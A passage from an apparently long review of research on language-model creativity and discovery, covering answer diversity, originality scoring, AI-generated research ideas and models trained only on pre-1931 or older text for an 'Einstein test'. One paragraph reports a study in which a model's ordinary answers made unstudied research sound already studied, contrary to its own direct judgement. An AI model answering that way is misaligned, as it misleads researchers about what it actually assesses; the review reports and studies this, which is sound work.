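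Preference training commonly includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. With this penalty, the best possible model divides its probability among equally good answers according to

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 60% of its metaphors, to a weaver in 30% and to a thief in 10%, and that all three metaphors are equally good. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, and the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 6, and the river's share rises to 98%. A mild preference for familiar answers ($\alpha$) can therefore make answers almost identical if the penalty ($\beta$) is weak enough.

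We cannot judge from the estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 how far this happens in practice, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. They do support the direction of the effect. A direct test would be to remove the familiarity bonus from the reward, retrain the model and see whether the variety returns.

Other causes may contribute. *ECHO* (2026) describes a collapse in preference training caused by a shift in the model's internal state, which the training objective barely penalises, rather than by raters' taste. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may favour the writing styles of the models that produced their training examples. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found little sign that later training strengthens a model's preference for predictable writing. It made models' own writing more predictable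 but barely changed which writing they preferred. A stronger preference would make the problem worse whenever developers used the model as a judge.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no retraining. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each. In their example, asking for one joke five times produced the same joke about a coffee getting mugged each time, while the new request produced five different jokes. They argue that the most likely answer to the usual request is one typical joke, while the most likely answer to the new one is a varied set, which is closer to the range the model learned in pretraining.

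Diversity here is 100% minus the average embedding similarity. The table compares prompts that ask for one answer at a time, a plain list, or a list with probabilities.

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Asking for probabilities raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its original level. Human raters also found these answers the most varied on all three tasks, so the gain was not just a result of using embeddings to measure diversity. But most of the gain came from asking for a list. For jokes, a plain list accounted for 28.8 points of the 32.5-point gain.

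*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the probabilities help much. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers when asked for up to 100 of them in a plain list, and 87.2% when asked for probabilities as well. Putting the request in the model's standing instructions had a larger effect than adding probabilities, lowering coverage to 76.3% for the plain list and 77.6% for the list with probabilities.

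The basic method also lowers answer quality. Another language model, acting as judge, scored its answers about four points lower than single answers for smaller models and about three points lower for larger ones. Adding an instruction to think step by step largely removed this loss. *Verbalized Sampling* reports no loss of factual accuracy or safety, and the extra variety helped in at least one practical task. When GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 mathematics problems for training a smaller model, the smaller model's accuracy was 26.1% when the problems were requested one at a time, 30.5% with plain lists and 32.7% with probabilities.

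Raising the temperature is an even simpler way to get different answers, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research by Peeperkorn and colleagues in which higher temperatures made text less coherent and only slightly more novel.

Developers can also change what training rewards. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such methods, including DivPO, which keeps rare but high-quality answers when selecting examples for preference training, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

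## Scoring the originality of texts and research ideas

Prompting can make fifty jokes about coffee differ from one another, but they may all be old. An original answer must differ from what already exists, so a score for originality depends on what the answer is compared with. Researchers mostly compare it with other people's answers to the same question, the text the model learned from, or the earlier literature on the subject. These comparisons can give opposite results. For example, a child who works out alone that two odd numbers always add up to an even number may be the only pupil in the class to notice it, but mathematicians have known it since antiquity.

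### Unusual uses for a shoe

Psychologists often measure originality with the alternate uses task, in which people have a few minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object. Trained raters then score each answer from 1 to 5, based on how uncommon it is among the answers collected, how remote it is from what people usually think of, and how clever it is.

Rating thousands of answers is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. The simplest method represents the object and the answer as embedding vectors and calculates the distance between them as 1 minus their cosine. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using a shovel to throw tennis balls for a dog, where the vectors are 68 degrees apart, the cosine is 0.37 and the distance is 0.63. This method measures only how remote the answer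 is from the object, so an irrelevant answer can also score well. A newer program, OCSAI, is a language model trained on 27,217 human-rated answers. Its scores have reached a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, compared with 0.20 for the distance method.

Those correlations come from answers that people wrote. Domanti and colleagues tested automated raters on a mix of answers from 81 students and 81 separate chats with GPT-4o. For each rater, they used that rater's scores to divide the students into a more creative half and a less creative half. The table shows the average ratings.

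| Rater | GPT-4o's answers | More creative students | Less creative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people, full answers | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| OCSAI, full answers | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, full answers | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 |
| OCSAI, core ideas only | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4o, core ideas only | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 |

The human raters ranked the more creative students first, while the automated raters ranked GPT-4o first. Much of GPT-4o's advantage came from the detail in its answers. When the researchers cut every answer down to its core idea, the automated raters no longer ranked GPT-4o first, although OCSAI scored it almost the same as the more creative students. The human raters scored only the full answers, so the experiment cannot show whether detail affects human ratings too. Domanti and colleagues also cite a study by Arora and colleagues in which OCSAI still gave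 models' answers higher scores after similar cuts.

The comparison with the more creative half of the students is unfair to GPT-4o, because the same ratings decided which students were in that half. Even if the students differed only by luck, the half with the higher scores would beat the average. The human ratings also distinguish poorly between answers, since 94% of the ratings were exactly 2.

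How uncommon an answer is depends on whose answers are in the collection, and GPT-4o supplied 3,548 of the 4,813 answers here. Suppose 60 of its 81 chats suggest using a shoe as a plant pot, but only one student does. Adding the model's answers to the collection would make the student's answer look less original, even though it is rare among students.

### Borrowing from a distant source

Human ratings can also show whether a technique that helps people come up with ideas works for models. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026), 140 people and seven models invented features for everyday products. Some had to borrow a property from a randomly chosen source, such as a cactus when the product was a backpack. Others had to identify a user need and design a feature to meet it. OpenAI's o3 rewrote all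 2,800 ideas in the same plain style, and about 1,000 people rated them from 1 to 5.

The random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93, but it did not help the models overall. The models' ideas were more original on average both with and without it. With a source, o3 averaged 3.83 and Claude Sonnet 4 3.76, while Llama 3.3 70B, at 3.02, did not reliably score higher than people.

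Liu, Dubova and colleagues suggest that a source helps only when it leads to ideas beyond those that a person or model would reach anyway. The results for distant sources fit this explanation. For o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, borrowing raised originality by 0.12 points in the more distant half of the pairings and by 0.24 points in the most distant tenth. These gains are smaller than the 0.36 points that people gained across all pairings. Some of the human gain could come from the other instruction, to think about users' needs, which may have steered people towards sensible, familiar ideas. The experiment had no group that invented a feature without either instruction.

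People and models also borrowed different things. Given a pickle as the source of ideas for a car, people often proposed green, bumpy paint, while a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. One of the researchers classified all the borrowed ideas by what they took from the source. No second person checked the classification, but the usefulness ratings are consistent with it. Among the most original tenth of borrowed ideas, people's were about as original as models' but scored 0.81 points lower for usefulness. For example, one person's green desk, which smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed, scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness.

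An absurd idea can therefore get a high originality rating. The ratings also reflect what surprises an ordinary person, because nobody in this experiment searched for existing products or patents. A model trained on descriptions of far more inventions than its raters know about could get a high rating for an existing invention they had never heard of.

### New sequences of words

Comparing an answer with the model's training text avoids that problem, at least for copied wording. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, counted how many sequences of four, five or six words in a model's answer appeared nowhere in its training data. Random words would do very well on this count, so the researchers combined it with a quality score from GPT-4o:

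$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2oq}{o + q}$$

Here $o$ is the share of word sequences that are new and $q$ is the quality, both between 0 and 1. The score is their harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are fairly high. An answer with $o = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$ scores 0.4, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.45. Gibberish with $o = 1$ and $q = 0.02$ scores 0.04, although its ordinary average is 0.51.

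The models completed stories, wrote lines of poetry and solved practical problems with household objects. In the initial results, base models were less novel on average than the human-written examples, mostly because their answers were lower in quality. The revised paper, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, adds newer models and limits this conclusion to some base models. Larger models and those with later training were more novel, mainly because quality improved. Prompting for novelty had a much smaller effect, and often made the wording newer but lowered quality. Raising the temperature made the wording steadily newer, but past a certain point quality fell so far that the score combining the two also fell.

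The small model OLMo-7B-Instruct beat the human examples at poetry. GPT-4o scored the quality of OLMo's lines at 0.62 and people's at 0.63, but 71% of OLMo's five-word sequences were new, compared with 36% of people's. The comparison may favor OLMo, because the human examples came from the internet and some may be in the training data. A line that is already there scores zero for originality, even if it was original when it was written.

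The larger limitation is that new wording can express an old idea. A poet who writes that "the hours slide downstream towards a sea without a name" has probably produced several new five-word sequences, but comparing time to a river is familiar. Conversely, a scientist can announce a real discovery in stock phrases. The method also requires access to the training data, which the developers of the leading models do not publish.

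### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Research ideas need to be compared with earlier research, and specialists are the obvious people to do this. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers to propose one project each on better ways of prompting language models. For each proposal, a program based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied another on the same topic. The program read related papers, generated 4,000 ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the roughly 200 that remained. A model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing their source.

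Reviewers rated the model's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, on a scale from 1 to 10. This difference was statistically significant in three tests. The overall scores were 4.85 for the model's ideas and 4.68 for the researchers', a difference too small to show which were better.

The model had some advantages. Each of its proposals was the one it ranked highest in a large batch, while 37 of the 49 researchers thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the researchers placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas, so they were not submitting their best work. The reviewers agreed with one another only a little more than the 50% expected by chance. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked near the top or bottom, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time. The best automated judge agreed with the reviewers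 53.3% of the time.

The same team ran a second experiment to test whether the ideas led to good projects. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

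| Score (1–10) | Human, proposal | Human, finished project | Model, proposal | Model, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures, and the model's early lead did not last. Its final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance.

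Some of the model's proposals required more work than a researcher could do in three months. One included a study with native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer of the proposal had called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the proposal replaced the speakers with an automated judge, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. Researchers made changes like this to six of the model's ideas, but removing those ideas from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

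The strangest result is that reviewers' novelty scores for the model's ideas fell by about a point after the ideas were tested. Testing a method doesn't change how close it is to earlier work, and the researchers had to keep the original method. Reviewers may have recognised old methods more easily in working code, or disappointing results may have made the ideas seem less original. In either case, a novelty score for a proposal is a poor substitute for carefully comparing it with the literature.

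### Proposals from newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may have better ideas. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between April 2025 and September 2026. The models could search papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these with papers people published in 2026, but nobody carried out the proposals.

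The models' proposals matched few of the new papers, reaching only 18% of the human baseline, which was how often the 2026 papers shared ideas with one another. In one area, one model's proposals covered most of the tasks and most of the methods in the human papers, but at best about half of the pairings of a task with a method. Proposals matched human papers far more often on the problem than on the approach. In two examples, the human paper changed the neural network itself, while a model's proposal added software around an unchanged network.

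A low match could mean that the models' ideas were bad, or that they were original. To find out, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers score 96 proposals and 96 of the published papers without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. The gap was wider for expected success, where the proposals averaged 50.4 and the papers 70.7. Reviewers expected less success from proposals that matched no human paper (46.6) than from those that matched one (54.2), so they did not see the unmatched proposals as overlooked opportunities.

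This comparison is less favorable to the models than the 2024 one, because it sets untested proposals against research that had already worked well enough to publish. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, which may have influenced their scores. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and their results varied widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored above the papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, but below them for feasibility and expected success.

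Agreement with later human research is also a weak guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the largest number of human ideas but received the lowest ratings. A match shows that a model predicted what people would do next, which is useful for forecasting but nearly the opposite of having an idea nobody else would have had.

### Automated novelty checks

Expert reviews are expensive, so researchers have built automated originality checks into "AI scientists", systems that generate ideas, run experiments and write papers. The check determines which ideas the system pursues. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model disguised each of 95 published papers as four new proposals. A good check should reject these 380 proposals when it can search the original papers, and accept most of them when the researchers remove the originals.

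The researchers also had a model generate ideas from older papers and picked 400 that contained something absent from the earlier literature but present in later papers. A good check should accept these. The table shows how often seven existing checks and the researchers' own, ClaimNov, rejected each group.

| Check | Disguised copies | Same copies, original removed | Ideas that people later published |
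|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100% | 94.5% | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 100% | 23.9% | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 96.8% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 95.3% | 30.8% | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 88.9% | 68.4% | 98.5% |
| ARC | 22.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 96.6% | 4.7% | 1.5% |

Si and colleagues' filter rejects nearly everything, so it looks perfect if judged by the first column alone. ScholarEval accepts everything, although this partly reflects a threshold that the auditors had to choose. One current check, CoI-Agent, did almost as well as ClaimNov, and the difference was not statistically reliable, so Liu, Zhao and colleagues go too far when they conclude that current checks largely cannot tell what is new.

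ClaimNov divides a proposal into two or three separate claims, finds similar claims in earlier papers and rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. A language model then uses all the ratings to accept or reject the proposal. ClaimNov rejected 1.5% of the ideas that people later published, compared with 11.8% when the same model saw only the most similar abstracts. Judging claims separately helps because most good research reuses something. When the researchers inserted one old contribution into each of 100 new proposals, ClaimNov accepted 91 and CoI-Agent accepted 76.

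These tests are easier than real use. For the disguised copies, each check had at most 20 papers to consult rather than the whole literature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the disguises and also judged almost every check, which may have made the copies easier to detect. ClaimNov was also poor at identifying a specific predecessor. On 160 real papers whose reviewers had named an earlier work containing one of the contributions, it ranked that work first only 21% of the time, compared with 37% for simply choosing the paper with the most similar embedding.

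When a scientist asks a chatbot whether an idea is new, the answer also may not reflect the model's own judgement. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested this with 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a direct judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% of them as unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The ordinary answers made the questions sound partly studied and exaggerated what related papers had established. More capable models tended to judge more accurately but also had larger gaps between judgement and answer. Building the answer from the model's judgement and separate checks of the cited papers raised the share of clear answers from 8% to 95%.

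### What a novelty score responds to

Another way to test a novelty score is to keep the paper the same and change the literature it is compared with. Liu and Zhai (2026) used three rules for this in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*. A paper's score should fall when the comparison set covers more of its content, rise when the set becomes less relevant, and fall when the set comes from a later period. They tested ten systems, eight of them on all three rules, with 100 papers from each of ten research topics.

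The simplest system measures the distance between a paper's embedding and that of its nearest neighbour. Its score fell in essentially every case when the researchers added a copy of the paper to the comparison set, and in 99% of cases when they added a paraphrase. But when they scattered a quarter of the paper's claims across several other papers, the score fell in only 66% of cases. No single neighbour resembles the whole paper in that case, so this method can fail to detect that all the parts of an idea are already known.

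The systems did worst when the test involved time. Liu and Zhai divided the earlier literature into four periods with equal numbers of papers, and a paper's score should fall from each period to the next. The best system put all four scores in the right order for only 24% of papers, though this is still much better than the 4% or so (one in 24) expected by chance. Scores from two of the systems also showed a reliable downward trend across most topics.

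A harder test compared each paper with later ones, which are the most likely to contain its ideas. No system reliably gave a lower originality score against these than against the most recent earlier papers, and the nearest-neighbour system tended to give a higher one. Liu and Zhai suspect that such systems partly detect the vocabulary of a period, which differs more from the paper's the further one goes back or forward in time. The result was no better for papers whose later comparison set included work that cited them, which counts against the explanation that the later papers didn't contain the ideas.

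Human novelty ratings have a different weakness, because they are hard to separate from quality. Liu and Zhai selected conference papers whose reviewers agreed that their novelty was high or low. For at least 93% of these papers, the novelty rating matched the conference's decision to accept or reject. The automated system RAG-Novelty apparently recognised good papers without comparing them with other work. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' technical novelty ratings, and the correlation was still 0.68 when the researchers gave it the related literature of a different, randomly chosen paper. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared.

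Agreement with reviewers alone does not show that a program measures novelty. Using language models as reviewers may not solve this problem. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites work by Shin and colleagues in which models' reviews concentrated on technical validity and focused less on novelty than experts' reviews did.

### Choosing experiments

A model can be useful in research without having original ideas if it is good at choosing what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill with eight unpublished problems in AI development, such as selecting training data. The model under test described experiments, a separate coding program carried them out, and the model interpreted the results. The coding program was the same in every run. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked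 under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem was the baseline.

The main score is the computing time an expert needs to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needs, so a model that takes half as long as the expert scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the best score has doubled about every three months. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled about every 15 months.

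Someone can get a high score using only familiar methods. Suppose ten published methods might solve a problem, only one works, and each takes four hours to test. A researcher who tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average, or 22 hours. One who tries the right method second needs eight hours and scores 22/8, or 2.75.

Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how new their methods were. The possible labels were a known recipe with adjusted settings, a new combination of known parts, a modification of at least one part, and an invention with a part that did not exist before. Combinations and modifications became more common as scores rose, but there were no inventions among the 540 submissions or about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

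The human experts produced no inventions either, so the result does not show that people are more inventive than models. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were adjusted recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications. Forty hours of computing and a fixed target may leave little reason to invent. The labels also come from an automated comparison with the literature, and if that comparison finds precedents where there are none, it would miss inventions by both people and models.

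Every problem in *TasteVal* also came with a clear measure of success, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts it was compared with had been able to see their scores, and four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop. The researchers still supplied the problems, so the test could not measure whether a model would choose one worth solving.

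## Asking models with old knowledge to make later discoveries

Researchers can train a model only on text written before a famous discovery, then test whether it reaches the same answer. They already know how much that discovery mattered, whereas anyone scoring a new research idea has to guess. As long as the training data contains no later text, the model cannot be remembering the answer.

### The Einstein test

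The best-known version of this test comes from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In February 2026, according to IISc's *Fireside Chat*, a transcript from the Indian Institute of Science, he described training a system on knowledge up to about 1911 and then seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He said that today's systems couldn't do this and that success was still a few years away. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would consider a system that passed the test to be artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

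Hassabis's only criterion is that the system arrives at the theory. He did not specify what it would be asked, how many attempts it would get or who would judge the answer.

Five researchers published a more detailed protocol, also called the Einstein Test, in May 2026. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough and assembles the knowledge available before it. The testers tell the system which problems puzzled scientists at the time. Other experts act as its research assistants and give it the results of any experiment that was possible in that period. The run ends when the system reports success, sticks to a wrong answer or gives up. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it.

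Formal equivalence is a clear standard for general relativity, because two sets of equations either make the same predictions or don't. It would be much harder to apply to evolution by natural selection, which Darwin stated in words.

Einstein would also have failed under the rule about wrong answers. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts that he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published incorrect equations in 1913, and that Einstein at first believed only details remained. He needed two more years to find the correct equations. A fairer rule would let a system withdraw an answer and continue.

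The 1911 cutoff makes Hassabis's test easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein realised that acceleration mimics gravity and published the idea in a review article. A complete collection of physics from before 1911 would therefore include the central premise of general relativity, and the system would only have to develop the theory from it. A cutoff of 1906 would test whether the system could think of the premise itself.

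### Building a model from old text

The largest attempt at such a model by April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. That is about a twentieth of the text used in the main pretraining stage of Olmo 3's larger model.

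Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of this text came from scanned pages, and the software that converts scans into text makes many mistakes. In one passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Emerald City" came out as "Emerald Cit4". In controlled experiments, models trained on standard machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which would ruin a test of whether a model with old knowledge can make later discoveries.

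To measure how much training on old text lowered the model's scores, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but trained it on web pages. The twin scored higher on average. The gap shrank by about half when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, and the two models did similarly well on basic language and number tasks. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and the different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap.

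Fine-tuning on ordinary chatbot conversations would also teach the model modern ideas, so Levine and colleagues first made training examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies, and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this stage, an earlier, smaller version answered in the numbered lists typical of the modern internet. A judge trained on modern physics could similarly reward modern-sounding physics.

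Levine and colleagues also tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program. They showed the models a few Python functions, then gave them problems from a standard test and allowed 100 attempts at each. The old-text models did far worse than their modern counterparts, though they improved slowly as they got larger. All their correct answers were simple one-line programs or small edits of the examples.

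In one case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the example and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The number of attempts weakens that conclusion, because a model that makes the right change only 3% of the time has a 95% chance of making it at least once in 100 attempts. Comparing how often the model made this change with how often it made other one-character changes would give better evidence.

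### Checking for later knowledge

Some later text got into talkie's training data. When a user asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and three of his laws, but gave the wrong dates for two of the laws. It also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues had used a program to filter out documents with anachronisms, but it missed some. Later text can get in through modern introductions or footnotes in old books, or through modern documents with the wrong date in a library catalogue.

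Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested for such leaks more systematically. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text written between 1700 and 1913. To teach it to follow instructions without modern influence, they used only answers made up of words from a historical source and common words such as "the".

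One of their tests measures how much a description of an event surprises a model:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\ln P(\text{description})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole description, and a byte is roughly one letter. A score of 1 means that the model gives each letter a probability of one half on average. TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, so the average probability per letter fell from about 0.42 to 0.33. The scores of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed roughly the same across the centuries.

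This is good evidence that a model lacks most later knowledge, but an average over many events can hide a few that leaked, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain 1,744 events. The table shows how often a model gave a correct detail that was not in the question. GPT-1900 is a smaller model by Michael Hla.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
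| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because these models also failed to recall most of the events they should have known about. If TypewriterLM recalls only a fifth of the events its training text covers, recalling 0.6% of later events suggests that the text covers about 3% of them. The real share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall. It could be lower, because some correct details may be lucky guesses.

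Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later information to their source. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both facts appeared in serial publications, and the library's records dated every volume by the year its series began. A government report on minerals started in 1882, so even its volumes from after 1918 passed the filter.

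This kind of leak is especially worrying for the Einstein test because scientific journals are also long-running series. A single misdated volume from 1920 could contain an explanation of general relativity, and a broad test of historical knowledge might not reveal it. To check for such a leak, testers could search the training text for the new theory's terms and ask the model about minor results from the same years that it would have no reason to work out.

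### GPT-1900 and the problem of hints

Hla built GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, for Machina Mirabilis, a project to test whether a model with only nineteenth-century knowledge could reach the ideas of twentieth-century physics. Hla gave one version observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the spectrum of light from hot objects, and radioactive decay. Hla then used reinforcement learning to train this version, described in the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, to reason about why its physics failed. It scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

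According to the card, the base model was trained on 22 billion tokens written before 1900. But according to another card from the project, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard 22-billion-token model's training data includes some text from after 1900. Hla therefore also trained a version on data more strictly limited to pre-1900 text. Good answers from that version would be much better evidence of discovery.

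Even if the training data contains no later knowledge, the researcher's choice of evidence can give the model a strong hint. Suppose physicists in 1900 knew of 100 unexplained observations, and only three of them required a new theory. There are 161,700 ways to choose three. A researcher who shows the model the right three has already made that choice for it, and has also told it that its physics is wrong rather than incomplete. Physicists at the time did not know this, and many unexplained observations turn out to have ordinary explanations.

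Training can also pass on information about the modern explanation. A model that earns a higher reward for answers closer to that explanation can learn which kinds of answer succeed without gaining any new insight into physics.

A hint can also contain the whole discovery. A tester might ask whether a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space could tell that there was no gravity. Einstein's premise is that the physicist could not, so a model that guessed yes or no would be right half the time. Asking the model to reconcile Newton's law of gravity with special relativity gives away much less of the answer.

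Judges who know the modern theory may also read it into a vague answer. A model that says light consists of particles may sound like Einstein in 1905, but Newton had said so two centuries earlier, and his books would be in the training text. Einstein proposed more specifically that each particle's energy is proportional to the light's frequency, and a strict judge would require the model to state that relationship.

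A useful control would be to give the model equally persuasive hints towards a theory that turned out to be false, such as the nineteenth-century proposal that an unseen planet, Vulcan, caused a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit. If the model accepts Vulcan as readily as it accepts particles of light, it is probably just following the hints.

### What a small model's failure shows

Luo and colleagues also gave the historical models multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. On the harder set, GPT-1900's base model answered 23.9% correctly, TypewriterLM's 27.9% and talkie's 35.6%. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model about the size of GPT-1900, answered 51.6% correctly.

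A model that can barely answer school questions would fail to find general relativity even if learning from text could lead to such discoveries. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about frontier systems, which are trained far more, can reason at length and often use tools. Success would be more informative, because it would show that the task does not require a large model, provided the small one had no leaked later knowledge or strong hints.

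There may not be enough old text to repeat the test at the scale of the leading models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Their next step was a GPT-3-level model, which they hoped to release in the summer of 2026. Including other languages would add more text and more of the relevant physics, since talkie and TypewriterLM learned mainly from English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he read published in German.

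A model with a more recent cutoff has much more text to learn from. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, although the largest model has only 4 billion parameters. But people have had less time to see which recent discoveries are important.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) tests models on two tasks. In one, they propose chemical formulas for materials with specified properties. In the other, they propose changes to a DNA sequence that would produce a desired pattern of gene activity. A proposal counts as a discovery only if it exactly matches a result from after the model's cutoff.

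The study found that models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once. Kalai and colleagues had used the same quantity to predict how many birthdays a base model gets wrong, so a condition that leads to false statements may also help a model reach true ones it has never seen. Scoring by exact match avoids the problem of generous judges, but it can only test for new examples of a known kind, such as another material, and would not detect a new concept.

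### Removing a discovery's vocabulary

Researchers can also test leading models that have already read about a discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without the field's technical terms, so the model has to work out the solution instead of recalling it by name.

For general relativity, such a puzzle might describe travellers in a sealed box who feel pressed against the floor, without mentioning gravity, spacetime or Einstein. The model would have to propose a theory in which the travellers can never find out why they feel this.

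This is far cheaper than training a model from scratch, but it relies on the model not recognising the puzzle. In Avena and colleagues' experiments, some of the stronger models recognised famous probability problems in disguise, so models might also recognise general relativity, which is at least as famous. Researchers could ask each model afterwards which discovery the puzzle resembled and analyse the recognised ones separately, but a model might still use what it had learned without being able to name the source. The person who writes the puzzle also knows the solution, so their choice of details can hint at it as strongly as in the historical tests.

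### Whether a language model can invent premises

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models would fail the Einstein test and that training them on more text would not fix this. His argument uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when an astronomer calculates an orbit from the law of gravity. Induction finds a rule from many cases. Abduction proposes a cause or a new rule to explain a surprising result.

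Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He thinks a model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but he argues in four steps that it cannot invent those assumptions.

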